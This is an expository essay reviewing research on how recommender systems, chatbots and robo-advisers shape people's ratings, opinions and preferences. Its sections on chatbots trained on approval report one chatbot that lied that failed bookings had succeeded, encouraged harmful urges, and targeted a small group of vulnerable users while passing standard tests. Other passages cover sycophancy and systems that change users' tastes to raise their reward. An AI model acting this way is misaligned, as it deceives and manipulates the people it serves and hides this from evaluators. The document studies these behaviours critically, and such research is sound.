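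The predictions may have changed what people liked, or only the ratings they gave. Adomavicius and colleagues favor *anchoring* as the explanation, in which people start from a suggested number and adjust away from it too little. Their result for unreliable recommenders suggests that people must also think the number means something. In the first experiment, some participants saw the prediction before the episode and others saw it only afterwards, but the timing made no significant difference. A prediction seen afterwards can't have made the episode more enjoyable to watch, though it could have changed how someone remembered the episode or what she thought a fair rating would be.

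The same group went on to run three experiments on digital songs, presented in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*. The researchers write in an article reposted on The Lowdown Blog (2018) that 169 college students took part. In the first experiment, students saw a rating of one to five stars for each song and then said how much they would pay for it. They believed that the software had calculated the ratings from their own tastes, but the ratings were random. Each additional star raised the amount they would pay by 10 to 15 percent, according to the Carlson School at the University of Minnesota.

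The students could listen to samples, so they didn't need the star ratings to learn what a song sounded like. A listener may still reasonably give some weight to software that seems to predict their tastes, especially for a song they have heard only once.

These results are Barnesian in a narrow sense. The prediction of how one person would rate one joke became more accurate, but nobody became more consistent or more rational. The result fits poorly with the textbook model of choice, in which a person already has a ranking that a random number on a screen should not change much. So a site can make its predictions more accurate because people lack the settled preferences that its designers may have assumed.

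### Slanted recommendations and political opinions

Most recommenders choose what to show people rather than telling them how much they will like it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether this changes opinions. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a site they built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

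In the first three experiments, each participant started with a video the researchers had chosen and then picked each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A random half of participants got two recommendations on each side of the issue, while for the rest, three of the four agreed with the video they had just watched. Participants had to watch at least 30 seconds of each video before skipping ahead, and they spent 23 minutes on average. They answered questions on the policy about a week before and again immediately afterwards, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

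Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted recommendations reduced the liberal share of the videos conservatives watched by 12 percentage points and increased it by 6 points among liberals.

With skewed recommendations, even someone who picked videos at random would have watched more from one side. Her first pick would have a 3/4 chance of coming from the same side as the starting video. After that, the recommendations would lean towards whatever she had just watched, so the chances for her next three picks would be 5/8, 9/16 and 17/32. The average over the four picks is about 62%, against 50% with balanced recommendations. This 12-point difference is as large as the one among conservatives and twice the one among liberals, so the change in viewing doesn't require a change in how people choose. People did have preferences, since every group watched 4 to 5 points more from its own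 side than random picking would produce.

The recommendations barely changed people's policy views, and most of the effects could not be distinguished from zero. The exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the scale, and moderates who had started with a conservative video became 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved up one level on every five-point question.

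Small samples and unpersuasive videos don't explain this result. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The researchers also randomly assigned moderates a liberal or conservative first video, and this assignment shifted their opinions by two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could detect from the recommendations. The assigned first video, along with whatever it led people to, therefore had more influence than the slant of the recommendation list.

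The fourth experiment tested the effects of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues had to create one because, in their data, real YouTube recommendations became slightly more moderate after an extreme video. Participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either grew more extreme or did not, and they could not choose what to watch. Across all four experiments, the researchers found no substantial effect of the kind popular accounts of YouTube would predict.

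One session can't show what years of recommendations do, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it can. They add that small groups of susceptible people might react differently. But some longer studies have found similar results. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

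A more basic limitation is that the policy score measures opinions about the minimum wage, while a recommender models people's taste in videos. Someone could finish the session with the same opinion on wages and a new appetite for angry videos about them. Researchers could test for this by offering everyone the same balanced list at the end and checking whether the people who had received slanted recommendations chose differently.

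Differences between the two treatments may explain why a random number moved ratings by a third of its error while a slanted list hardly moved opinions. In the joke experiment, people saw a specific claim about themselves and answered on the same scale a moment later, on a subject where little was at stake. Nobody told the YouTube viewers what they were going to think, and many had probably held a view on gun control for years.

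### What people click on and what they say they want

If a platform changes what people watch without changing what they want, it matters whether the new selection suits them better. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined this on Twitter (now X). Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying or lingering for at least two minutes. The site also had a list of the most recent tweets from accounts a user follows.

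In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets from their ranked feed, hiding the page as it did so. At the same time, the researchers gathered ten tweets from the chronological list. Participants then read the tweets in a random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

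| Ranked feed compared with the chronological one | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expresses | +0.47 |
| The same, for political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| The same, for political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's randomized trials found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so by revealed preference they prefer it. But when asked about individual tweets, they like those in the ranked feed only very slightly more overall, and they like its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content predicts this kind of gap, but Milli and colleagues did not measure impulses, so they can't say that impulses cause the gap.

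What people say they want is an imperfect guide too. Milli and colleagues built a feed for each person from the ten tweets they rated highest out of about twenty. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from, rather than about twenty per person, might find civil tweets from opponents that people would be glad to read.

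The feedback loop also complicates the comparison. Milli and colleagues use the chronological list to represent people's own decisions about whom to follow, but people often discover accounts through the ranked feed. Writers may also have learned to produce the kind of tweets that the ranking promotes. The ranking may therefore have already influenced both lists, in which case its full effect could be larger than the difference between them.

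The study compares two feeds at one moment, so it doesn't show whether reading the angrier one has a lasting effect. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which Andrew Guess and others found that the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps, measured two weeks to three months after the start. But such experiments change the feeds of a limited number of people, so they can't detect what would happen if everyone's ranking changed and people began to write different things.

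### Outcomes, behavior or preferences

The studies reach different levels, and the two simulations reach theirs partly by assumption.

| Study | What changed | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues (simulation) | Which items people chose | Behavior, since tastes are fixed |
| Jiang and colleagues (simulation) | Interest in each item | Preference, by assumption |
| Cosley and colleagues; Adomavicius and colleagues | Ratings of films, shows and jokes | Behavior, possibly preference |
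| *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* | What people said they would pay for songs | Behavior, possibly preference |
| Liu and colleagues | Which videos people watched, and opinions very slightly | Behavior |
| Milli and colleagues | What the feed contained, and how people felt after each tweet | Outcome, with brief reactions |

The altered ratings are the hardest to classify. Giving a rating is a behavior, but ratings are also the usual evidence of what a person likes, and the payment results suggest that the effect extends beyond ratings. But the predictions had just as much effect when shown after the episode, which fits a change in judgment better than a change in taste.

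A delayed test could show whether the false prediction changed only people's ratings or also what they liked. The researchers could wait a month and then offer participants a second episode of the show alongside several others, with no predictions shown. If the false 4.5 had only influenced the rating, the people who saw it would choose that show no more often than the people who saw 1.5. If they did choose it more often, they might just be remembering that the site had recommended it. The researchers would therefore also have to tell everyone that the numbers had been random and check whether the difference remained.

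## Systems that score better by changing what people want

In the experiments with false ratings and slanted lists, researchers decided how they would try to influence people, but a recommender can also come to influence people's tastes without anyone deciding that it should. When developers train a recommender to collect as many clicks as possible over several weeks, it can raise its score by changing people's tastes if different tastes would lead them to click more. This is a form of steering in which the change in the user carries over from one day to the next.

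### Why a longer horizon can make the change pay

Suppose an app can show a user either cookery videos, which she already likes, or true-crime videos, which she mostly ignores. Cookery earns 0.5 clicks a day for as long as the app shows it. True crime earns only 0.3 on the first day, but her interest grows as she watches, so it earns 0.1 more each day until it reaches 0.9. (These numbers are invented too.)

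| Days counted | Total clicks from cookery | Total clicks from true crime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

The app will show her cookery if the developers train it on each day's clicks separately, but true crime if they train it on ten-day totals. Nobody has to tell the app to change her taste, and it needs no concept of taste. In *reinforcement learning*, a common method for problems like this, a program tries different actions and repeats those that led to higher total rewards. If earlier users clicked more after a few days of true crime, the program will show true crime to more people.

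The *horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a simplified case in which a person has two possible sets of tastes and can't go back after changing. They prove that whenever the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could before, changing the person earns more total reward over any sufficiently long horizon. In the example, the long-run average is 0.9 after the change and 0.5 before it, and the system recovers its early losses by the fifth day.

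Short horizons aren't necessarily safe. Clickbait gets clicks today but reduces users' trust later, so an app that maximizes today's clicks will show it, while an app with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A system with a short horizon can also change people's tastes by accident, even though doing so doesn't improve its score.

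The clicks alone wouldn't show whether the user had acquired a new taste, formed a habit or only discovered a taste they already had, and the app's score would be the same in all three cases.

### Simulated users

Developers might try to avoid the problem by training a system only on immediate rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this can fail. They call an incentive "hidden" if a system would score better by acting on it but learns to behave as if it weren't there. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the scoring rule stays the same.

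One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating, like showing true crime on the first day, gives up some reward now to get more later. Programs trained only on the current round's reward should defect, and with ordinary training they did.

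Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate scored well because their earlier cooperation raised their later rewards, so they spread. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, although each copy was still trained to maximize only the current round's reward. Q-learning, another common method, also led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs, without any copying. The program usually repeated its previous move, so cooperation tended to occur in rounds where the rewards were already high, and the method overestimated the value of cooperating.

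They also built a small simulation of a news site in which a reader's interest in a topic always rises when the site puts that topic at the top of her page. Readers also visit more often if the top article interests them. Interests were therefore bound to change, so the experiment tested only whether population-based training would make them change more. With population-based training, the site's predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically until only one type was left. Some of the accuracy may therefore have come from losing readers who were hard to predict, which requires no change in anyone's preferences.

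As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the copies between separate environments, so that the benefit of one copy's sacrifice went to the next copy. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that developers predict how a recommender will change users' tastes before they release it. The developers would train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer the users' tastes and how these change. They would then use the model to simulate the same users with the new recommender, and compare the resulting tastes with a baseline they consider safe. The paper uses two baselines, the users' initial tastes and the tastes they would develop from random recommendations.

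The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes. Training also rewarded the penalized recommender for items that users would have valued under the two safe standards.

| Tastes used to judge the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
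| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scored highest when judged by users' tastes at the time, but its items were worth about nothing when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalty corrected this and reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement might disagree.

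The simulated users follow the noisily rational rule, and they choose less randomly when they have certain tastes. A recommender can score higher with users who choose consistently, so it gains by moving them towards those tastes. They then behave more like the textbook person who always picks the best option. This would be Barnesian performativity through a real preference shift, but Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to include this incentive, so it can't show how common such incentives are.

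Their method also requires developers to know the equation that connects tastes to choices. If the equation ignores position, the model will count the effects of exposure as taste, as the recommenders in Chaney and colleagues' simulations did. A month of random videos can still influence what people want, and Carroll and colleagues offer it only as an approximation to having no recommender.

### Chatbots trained on approval

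A chatbot can influence people in more ways than a ranked list can, because it can argue, flatter and lie. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

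| Conversation | What the chatbot learned to do | What this would change in the user |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge | Encourage it | Possibly nothing, as the urge was already there |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking worked, or cast doubt on the trip | A belief, or the wish to travel |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | The decision |
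| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view | Possibly nothing |

Most of this behavior deceives or flatters users rather than changing what they want. The clearest exception is the chatbot that asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants to travel won't be annoyed about a failed booking, so her new preference is easier to satisfy than her old one.

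In the conversations about urges, Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement, because it may seem unfair to assume that users generally do. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

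Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on this behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot talked users out of their trips instead.

No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the set-up was unrealistic, such as users always having a good experience when they tried the harmful activity. The researchers also trained the chatbot to look only one or two exchanges ahead. When they extended this to as many as ten, training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot can learn to manipulate simulated users for immediate approval, but they don't properly test the longer-term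 incentive in the true-crime example.

### Real users over several weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied real people who talked to a chatbot regularly. The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting the model's internal activity with a steering vector (the term is unrelated to the steering of users). The warm versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of personal interest in the user.

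They recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each a version. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or politics and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. People who used the warm versions also felt sadder at the end of each week's conversations, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew. At the end of the month, they rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future, after the researchers adjusted for their answers at the start. In the single-session group,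 the warm versions had no detectable effect on this rating a month later.

Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and about 23% of participants showed signs of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. They found that using the warm versions for four weeks had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health.

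This is better evidence for a preference shift than any of the recommender experiments provide, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and asked about the same intention before and after. But they only measured an intention, on the last day of the daily conversations, and did not check six months later whether people had started using AI companions. Some participants may have learned that talking to a chatbot was nicer than they had expected, without any change in what they wanted. The adjustment also made the model more likely to agree with its users, so warmth may not explain the whole effect.

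The researchers set the warmth themselves, so the study doesn't show a system learning to increase future demand. But it suggests how ordinary training could increase it by accident. Developers often collect ratings after a single conversation, when warmth is most appealing. Training on those ratings may well produce a warmer chatbot, and people who use it for a month may then want more AI companionship, even if the chatbot was trained only to do well in single conversations.

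Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that a single conversation can affect a later choice. They asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But people who had talked to the AI became more willing to choose it afterward, whether or not they had initially wanted it.

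The human listeners were other participants in the study, so the comparison was with strangers rather than friends. Together with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study of 981 people. Daily conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Part of this shift may again be learning, but it would still affect what people choose next time.

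Other studies have examined *sycophantic* chatbots, which habitually agree with their users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans either to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social life (5.51 points compared with 5.70).

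The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, though three weeks may be too short for a difference to appear. People's attitudes changed in this study without a clear change in their social lives, whereas in the YouTube experiments viewing changed and opinions hardly did.

If users prefer sycophantic chatbots, companies have a reason to build them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three types without labels, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a clear preference for unconditional validation, and warns that this preference could reward companies for providing it.

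But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot that researchers had made more sycophantic than the baseline. The results can be reconciled because Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with deliberate neutrality and challenge, whereas this study compared it with a chatbot that may already have been about as agreeable as people like. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that moderate warmth had the strongest effects and that the warmest version put people off. Commercial pressure may therefore push chatbots towards moderate flattery but no further. That is only partly reassuring, because moderate warmth also produced the most attachment and the most demand for future companionship.

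### Which preferences count?

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she asks it to order her a burger. Carroll and colleagues use this case in their 2024 paper to ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier wishes or her present ones. The question becomes harder if the developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. It might have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. By the time she orders the burger, the assistant has made her perfectly happy, and she approves of what it has done.

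The paper represents a person's tastes, beliefs and moods at time *t* by θₜ. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ comes with its own reward function, which scores what the system does. Developers who want to maximize total reward must therefore say which θ does the scoring. In the true-crime example, with clicks as the measure of value, the ten-day totals would be:

| Tastes that score every day | Cookery | True crime |
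|---|---|---|
| Her initial tastes | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Her tastes on the day itself | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| Her tastes at the end | 5.0 | 9.0 |

Recommenders that maximize long-term clicks roughly score each outcome by the user's tastes at the time. Carroll and colleagues object that this can reward a system for changing those tastes. In their example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original self scores the first conspiracy video at −100, but his new self scores each later one at +100, so from the third video onwards the system gets a higher total score by converting him.

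Scoring by final tastes is worse in this respect, because it gives no weight to Bob's objections. The argument for it is that people often judge things better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, serving his initial tastes will keep him one, and will even pull him back if he begins to have doubts, so this rule is less safe than it looks. It can also push people away from the tastes it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however miserable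 he is.

They consider five other rules as well:

| Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Use the tastes the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Use the tastes of the day, but forbid any influence on them | Often the system may do nothing |
| Use the tastes of the day, and count only the immediate reward | It still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
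| Use one set of tastes that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| Act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without the system | Often the system may do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They assume the system knows all of the person's possible tastes and how those tastes change, so better data wouldn't solve the problem. Their tiny examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

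One candidate for the correct set of tastes is what a person would want after careful thought. In *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) start from a dilemma in behavioral economics. People make serious mistakes, so it isn't enough to respect whatever they choose. But they also want different things, so a policy that nudges everyone in the same direction will be wrong for some of them. They propose using algorithms as "thought partners" that help each person approach *reflective equilibrium*, the choice she would make using her best judgment and all the information available at the time.

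A thought partner is appealing because it could remind Alice of what she said about her health, ask whether anything has changed, and leave the decision to her. But her considered judgment would emerge from a conversation in which the algorithm chooses the questions and the order of the arguments. No one could check that judgment against what she would have concluded by herself, because there is no record of it. People may also not notice when a thought partner is poor. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot made people feel more understood than the neutral one did, but no more intellectually humble.

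A partial test would be to give similar people thought partners from different developers. If Alice's conclusions depended heavily on which one she used, it would be hard to call them her own. Even if they didn't, the thought partners might share a bias.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have a finished set of preferences to discover. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing urges through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and that people form them partly through the tools they use. Since a system will influence this process anyway, they propose limits on its influence. The system should not set a person's layers of preference against one another, lead her to something she will later regret, change her too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. The more uncertain its estimate of what she wants, the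 more it should keep her options open.

The limit on change compares her expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline:

Δ(t) = distance between her expected preferences at time t with the system and with the baseline

The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum δ. Suppose the user's interest in true crime would have stayed at 0.3 without the app. With the app, Δ is 0 on the first day and rises by 0.1 a day until it reaches 0.6. The sum reaches 1.0 after five days and 3.9 after ten, so a budget of 1 would stop the app on the fifth day, before the app had begun to benefit from the change. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her interest can be from the baseline at any time. Her interest could still change overnight by as much as δ.

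The main difficulty is choosing the baseline and the limits. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave these undecided, along with which changes count as improvements. A baseline without any system protects people from manipulation, but they point out that it would also protect an addiction. Their test for regret relies on the person's final preferences. Bob the conspiracy theorist regrets nothing, so only the other limits would protect him.

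### When people want to be changed

If the user had been watching chess lessons instead of true crime, every number in the example could be the same. She might find the lessons dull on the first day, gradually come to appreciate them, and look forward to them after a week. Few people would call this manipulation, and she might be grateful that the app continued to show them to her. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that Bob's case can seem harmless or even desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. A rule based only on the rewards therefore can't distinguish good influence from bad.

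The purpose of education and therapy is often to change the person. A good literature teacher hopes that some students will come to enjoy books they would never have picked up, and someone who seeks treatment for gambling wants to stop wanting to gamble. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that education should shape desire back to Aristotle. In earlier research, they also found that students' preferences about their education changed when someone corrected their mistaken beliefs about learning. To prevent such changes, a system would have to leave people misinformed. Krueger and colleagues want to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences without giving it an incentive to keep them fixed, because people should be able to respond to good arguments.

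Consent explains part of the difference. The gambler asked for treatment, and someone who signs up for a chess course knows roughly how it is meant to change her, but the true-crime viewer only opened a video app. Consent can't explain all of it, though. A ten-year-old who hates fractions has not agreed to learn them, and a rule requiring approval from every version of him, including the present one, would keep him out of school. Adults overrule him because they expect him to benefit, and his parents can look at what the school teaches and complain about it. The true-crime viewer has no such protection if the app's only measure of success is how much she clicks.

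## Robo-advisers and the investor assumed by portfolio theory

Robo-advisers, the automated investment services that Hayes tried out, use algorithms to choose and manage funds for each client. A client who signs up and then does nothing may end up with a rational investor's portfolio, even though her preferences and her knowledge of investing haven't changed.

### Mean-variance optimization

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets for an investor who cares only about how much she expects to earn and how uncertain the earnings are. He measured uncertainty by the *variance* of the return, which is the average squared distance between the return and its expected value. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The investor chooses the mix that maximizes:

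expected return − ½ · A · variance

A is her *risk aversion*. The higher it is, the more return she will give up to avoid a given amount of variance.

Suppose stocks have an expected return of 7% with a standard deviation of 16%, bonds have an expected return of 3% with a standard deviation of 5%, and the two are uncorrelated. If she puts a fraction *w* of her money in stocks, then:

expected return = 0.03 + 0.04w

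variance = 0.0256w² + 0.0025(1 − w)²

She should keep adding stocks until the extra return no longer makes up for the extra variance, which happens at:

w = (0.04/A + 0.0025) / 0.0281

With a risk aversion of 4 she puts 44% in stocks, and with a risk aversion of 8 she puts in 27%.

| Share in stocks | Expected return | Standard deviation | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | Nobody |
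| 9% | 3.4% | 4.8% | Someone who cares only about avoiding risk |
| 27% | 4.1% | 5.6% | Someone with a risk aversion of 8 |
| 44% | 4.8% | 7.6% | Someone with a risk aversion of 4 |
| 100% | 7.0% | 16.0% | Someone with a risk aversion of about 1.6 |

For any investor, a portfolio with 9% in stocks and the rest in bonds is better than one with only bonds, because it has a higher expected return and lower risk. The portfolios that offer the highest expected return for their level of risk form a curve called the *efficient frontier*. In this example, the frontier runs from 9% in stocks to 100%.

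The answer depends heavily on numbers nobody can observe, such as the expected return on stocks. If that return is 6% instead of 7%, the investor with a risk aversion of 4 should hold 36% in stocks, and if it is 8% she should hold 53%. Estimating returns from past prices can give strange results. Hayes notes that an optimizer using data from 2000 to 2008 would have put an unreasonable amount into real estate, commodities and emerging markets.

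### Where the risk number comes from

Few people could say what their risk aversion is, so robo-advisers estimate it with a questionnaire. Wealthfront, one of the companies Hayes studied, asked him eight questions. Most were about circumstances such as age, income and savings. One was whether he cared more about maximizing gains or minimizing losses, and another was what he would do if his investments lost 10% in a month. Posing as a 55-year-old with an income of $75,000, he received a risk score of 5.5 out of 10. The software then recommended a portfolio with 47% in stocks, 9% in real estate and 44% in bonds.

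Morningstar (2025) reviewed sixteen American robo-advisers and found no consensus on what to ask clients. Some companies ask a handful of questions and others more than a dozen, and Betterment focuses mainly on when clients will need their money. Clients also can't always overrule the result. At five of the companies Hayes used, he found it difficult or impossible to choose a riskier portfolio than the software recommended.

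The scores are also hard to compare across questionnaires. Hayes completed each one for the same imaginary 55-year-old, choosing answers that would indicate moderate risk tolerance, but the standard deviations of the resulting portfolios ranged from 4.9% to 8.1%. With the stocks and bonds in the example above, the portfolios at the two ends of that range would suit people with risk aversions of about 20 and 3.7, respectively.

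This makes it hard to apply revealed preference to a robo-adviser's clients. An economist who saw that a client held 44% in stocks might infer a risk aversion of 4, but the number could have come from the company's scoring rule, and the client might have been just as willing to hold 27% in stocks.

### How close the portfolios came

Hayes invested $27,712 in live accounts with sixteen North American robo-advisers from August 2017 to July 2018, and collected the portfolios that four others proposed. He also interviewed 28 executives, employees and former employees. To see how closely the portfolios matched the theory, he calculated what each would have returned from 2015 through 2017 and plotted the results against the efficient frontier for those years.

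The portfolios for the 55-year-old had an average return of 7.5% a year and a standard deviation of 6.6%, which put them close to the frontier. Portfolios for an imaginary 35-year-old were riskier but about as close. Typical portfolios of people who invest on their own were further away, and those of people with human advisers were furthest, especially after Hayes subtracted the advisers' usual fee of 1%.

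He calls this a case of strong, or Barnesian, performativity, in which the model changes the investor rather than market prices. Financial economists assume that investors are rational, and robo-advisers make the assumption true. In his account, the rational investor is the combination of client, money and software, while the clients are "calculative yet never themselves calculating".

Hayes's evidence for the match is weaker than the plot suggests. Markowitz's investor has to choose using the returns she expects, but Hayes drew the frontier from actual returns. He also opened his accounts in August 2017, so the companies recommended these portfolios after most of the three years had passed.

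The figures in his appendix allow a rough check of what the optimizers contributed. Wealthfront's six funds would have returned 7.7% a year with a standard deviation of 6.6%. Someone who split her money equally between two of them, the American stock fund and the American corporate bond fund, would have earned 7.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9%. American stocks did very well in those years, so almost any portfolio with plenty of them and some bonds would have landed near the frontier, which was drawn in hindsight. Being close to it is therefore poor evidence that someone followed the theory. Wealthfront could not have known in advance how well American stocks would do, and its wider spread of assets may have been the more sensible choice.

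Every robo-adviser in Hayes's sample refers to Markowitz's portfolio theory, directly or indirectly, on its website or in its regulatory filings, but the executives were less devoted to it than this implies. A former chief executive told Hayes that his company had used the theory about 80% for regulatory reasons and 20% because it seemed the best strategy. Another said he was "no mean-variance optimization devotee" and wanted portfolios he could defend. Robo-advisers manage money for inexperienced clients, and using a theory that won a Nobel prize helps to reassure regulators and discourage lawsuits.

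A theory can have effects whether or not its users believe in it, as with Black-Scholes. A bigger problem for Hayes's claim is that the companies don't always follow the optimizer's output. Each has an investment committee of three to five people who set the optimizer's inputs and can override its output. One vice-president said that the output was unsatisfying much of the time and had to be limited in some way. The clients' portfolios are therefore a compromise between the theory and the committee's judgment.

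### Keeping clients still

The software can keep a client near her target portfolio only if she leaves it alone, and companies work hard to make sure she does. Their apps avoid showing recent gains and losses. When the Dow Jones index fell 12% in two weeks in February 2018, the robo-advisers Hayes had used most sent him several emails telling him to stay calm, while those he had neglected sent far fewer. Several apps also have retirement calculators that clients can adjust freely without changing how their money is invested.

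One company began telling clients how much tax they would owe if they changed their portfolio. Its developer said that about 70% of those who saw the estimate gave up on the change, rising to about 90% when the tax was $50 or more. The developer didn't say how many would have given up anyway, so the effect of the message could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

Behavioral economics describes investors as overconfident and too frightened of losses. Hayes notes the irony that robo-adviser companies use methods from this field to prevent clients from acting that way. If the methods work, behavioral economics will describe those clients less accurately because companies have applied it, an effect called counterperformativity.

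Robo-adviser clients have changed their behavior in a limited sense, since they trade less than they otherwise might. Several of Hayes's informants said that 80 to 90% of clients were following the software's recommendations at any given time. But he found no sign that clients' preferences had changed. None of the users in his preliminary interviews cared much about being a rational investor or following a passive strategy. They liked robo-advisers because they were cheap, accepted small deposits and required little effort. Nothing in the study suggests that clients would choose efficient portfolios for themselves if the companies shut down.

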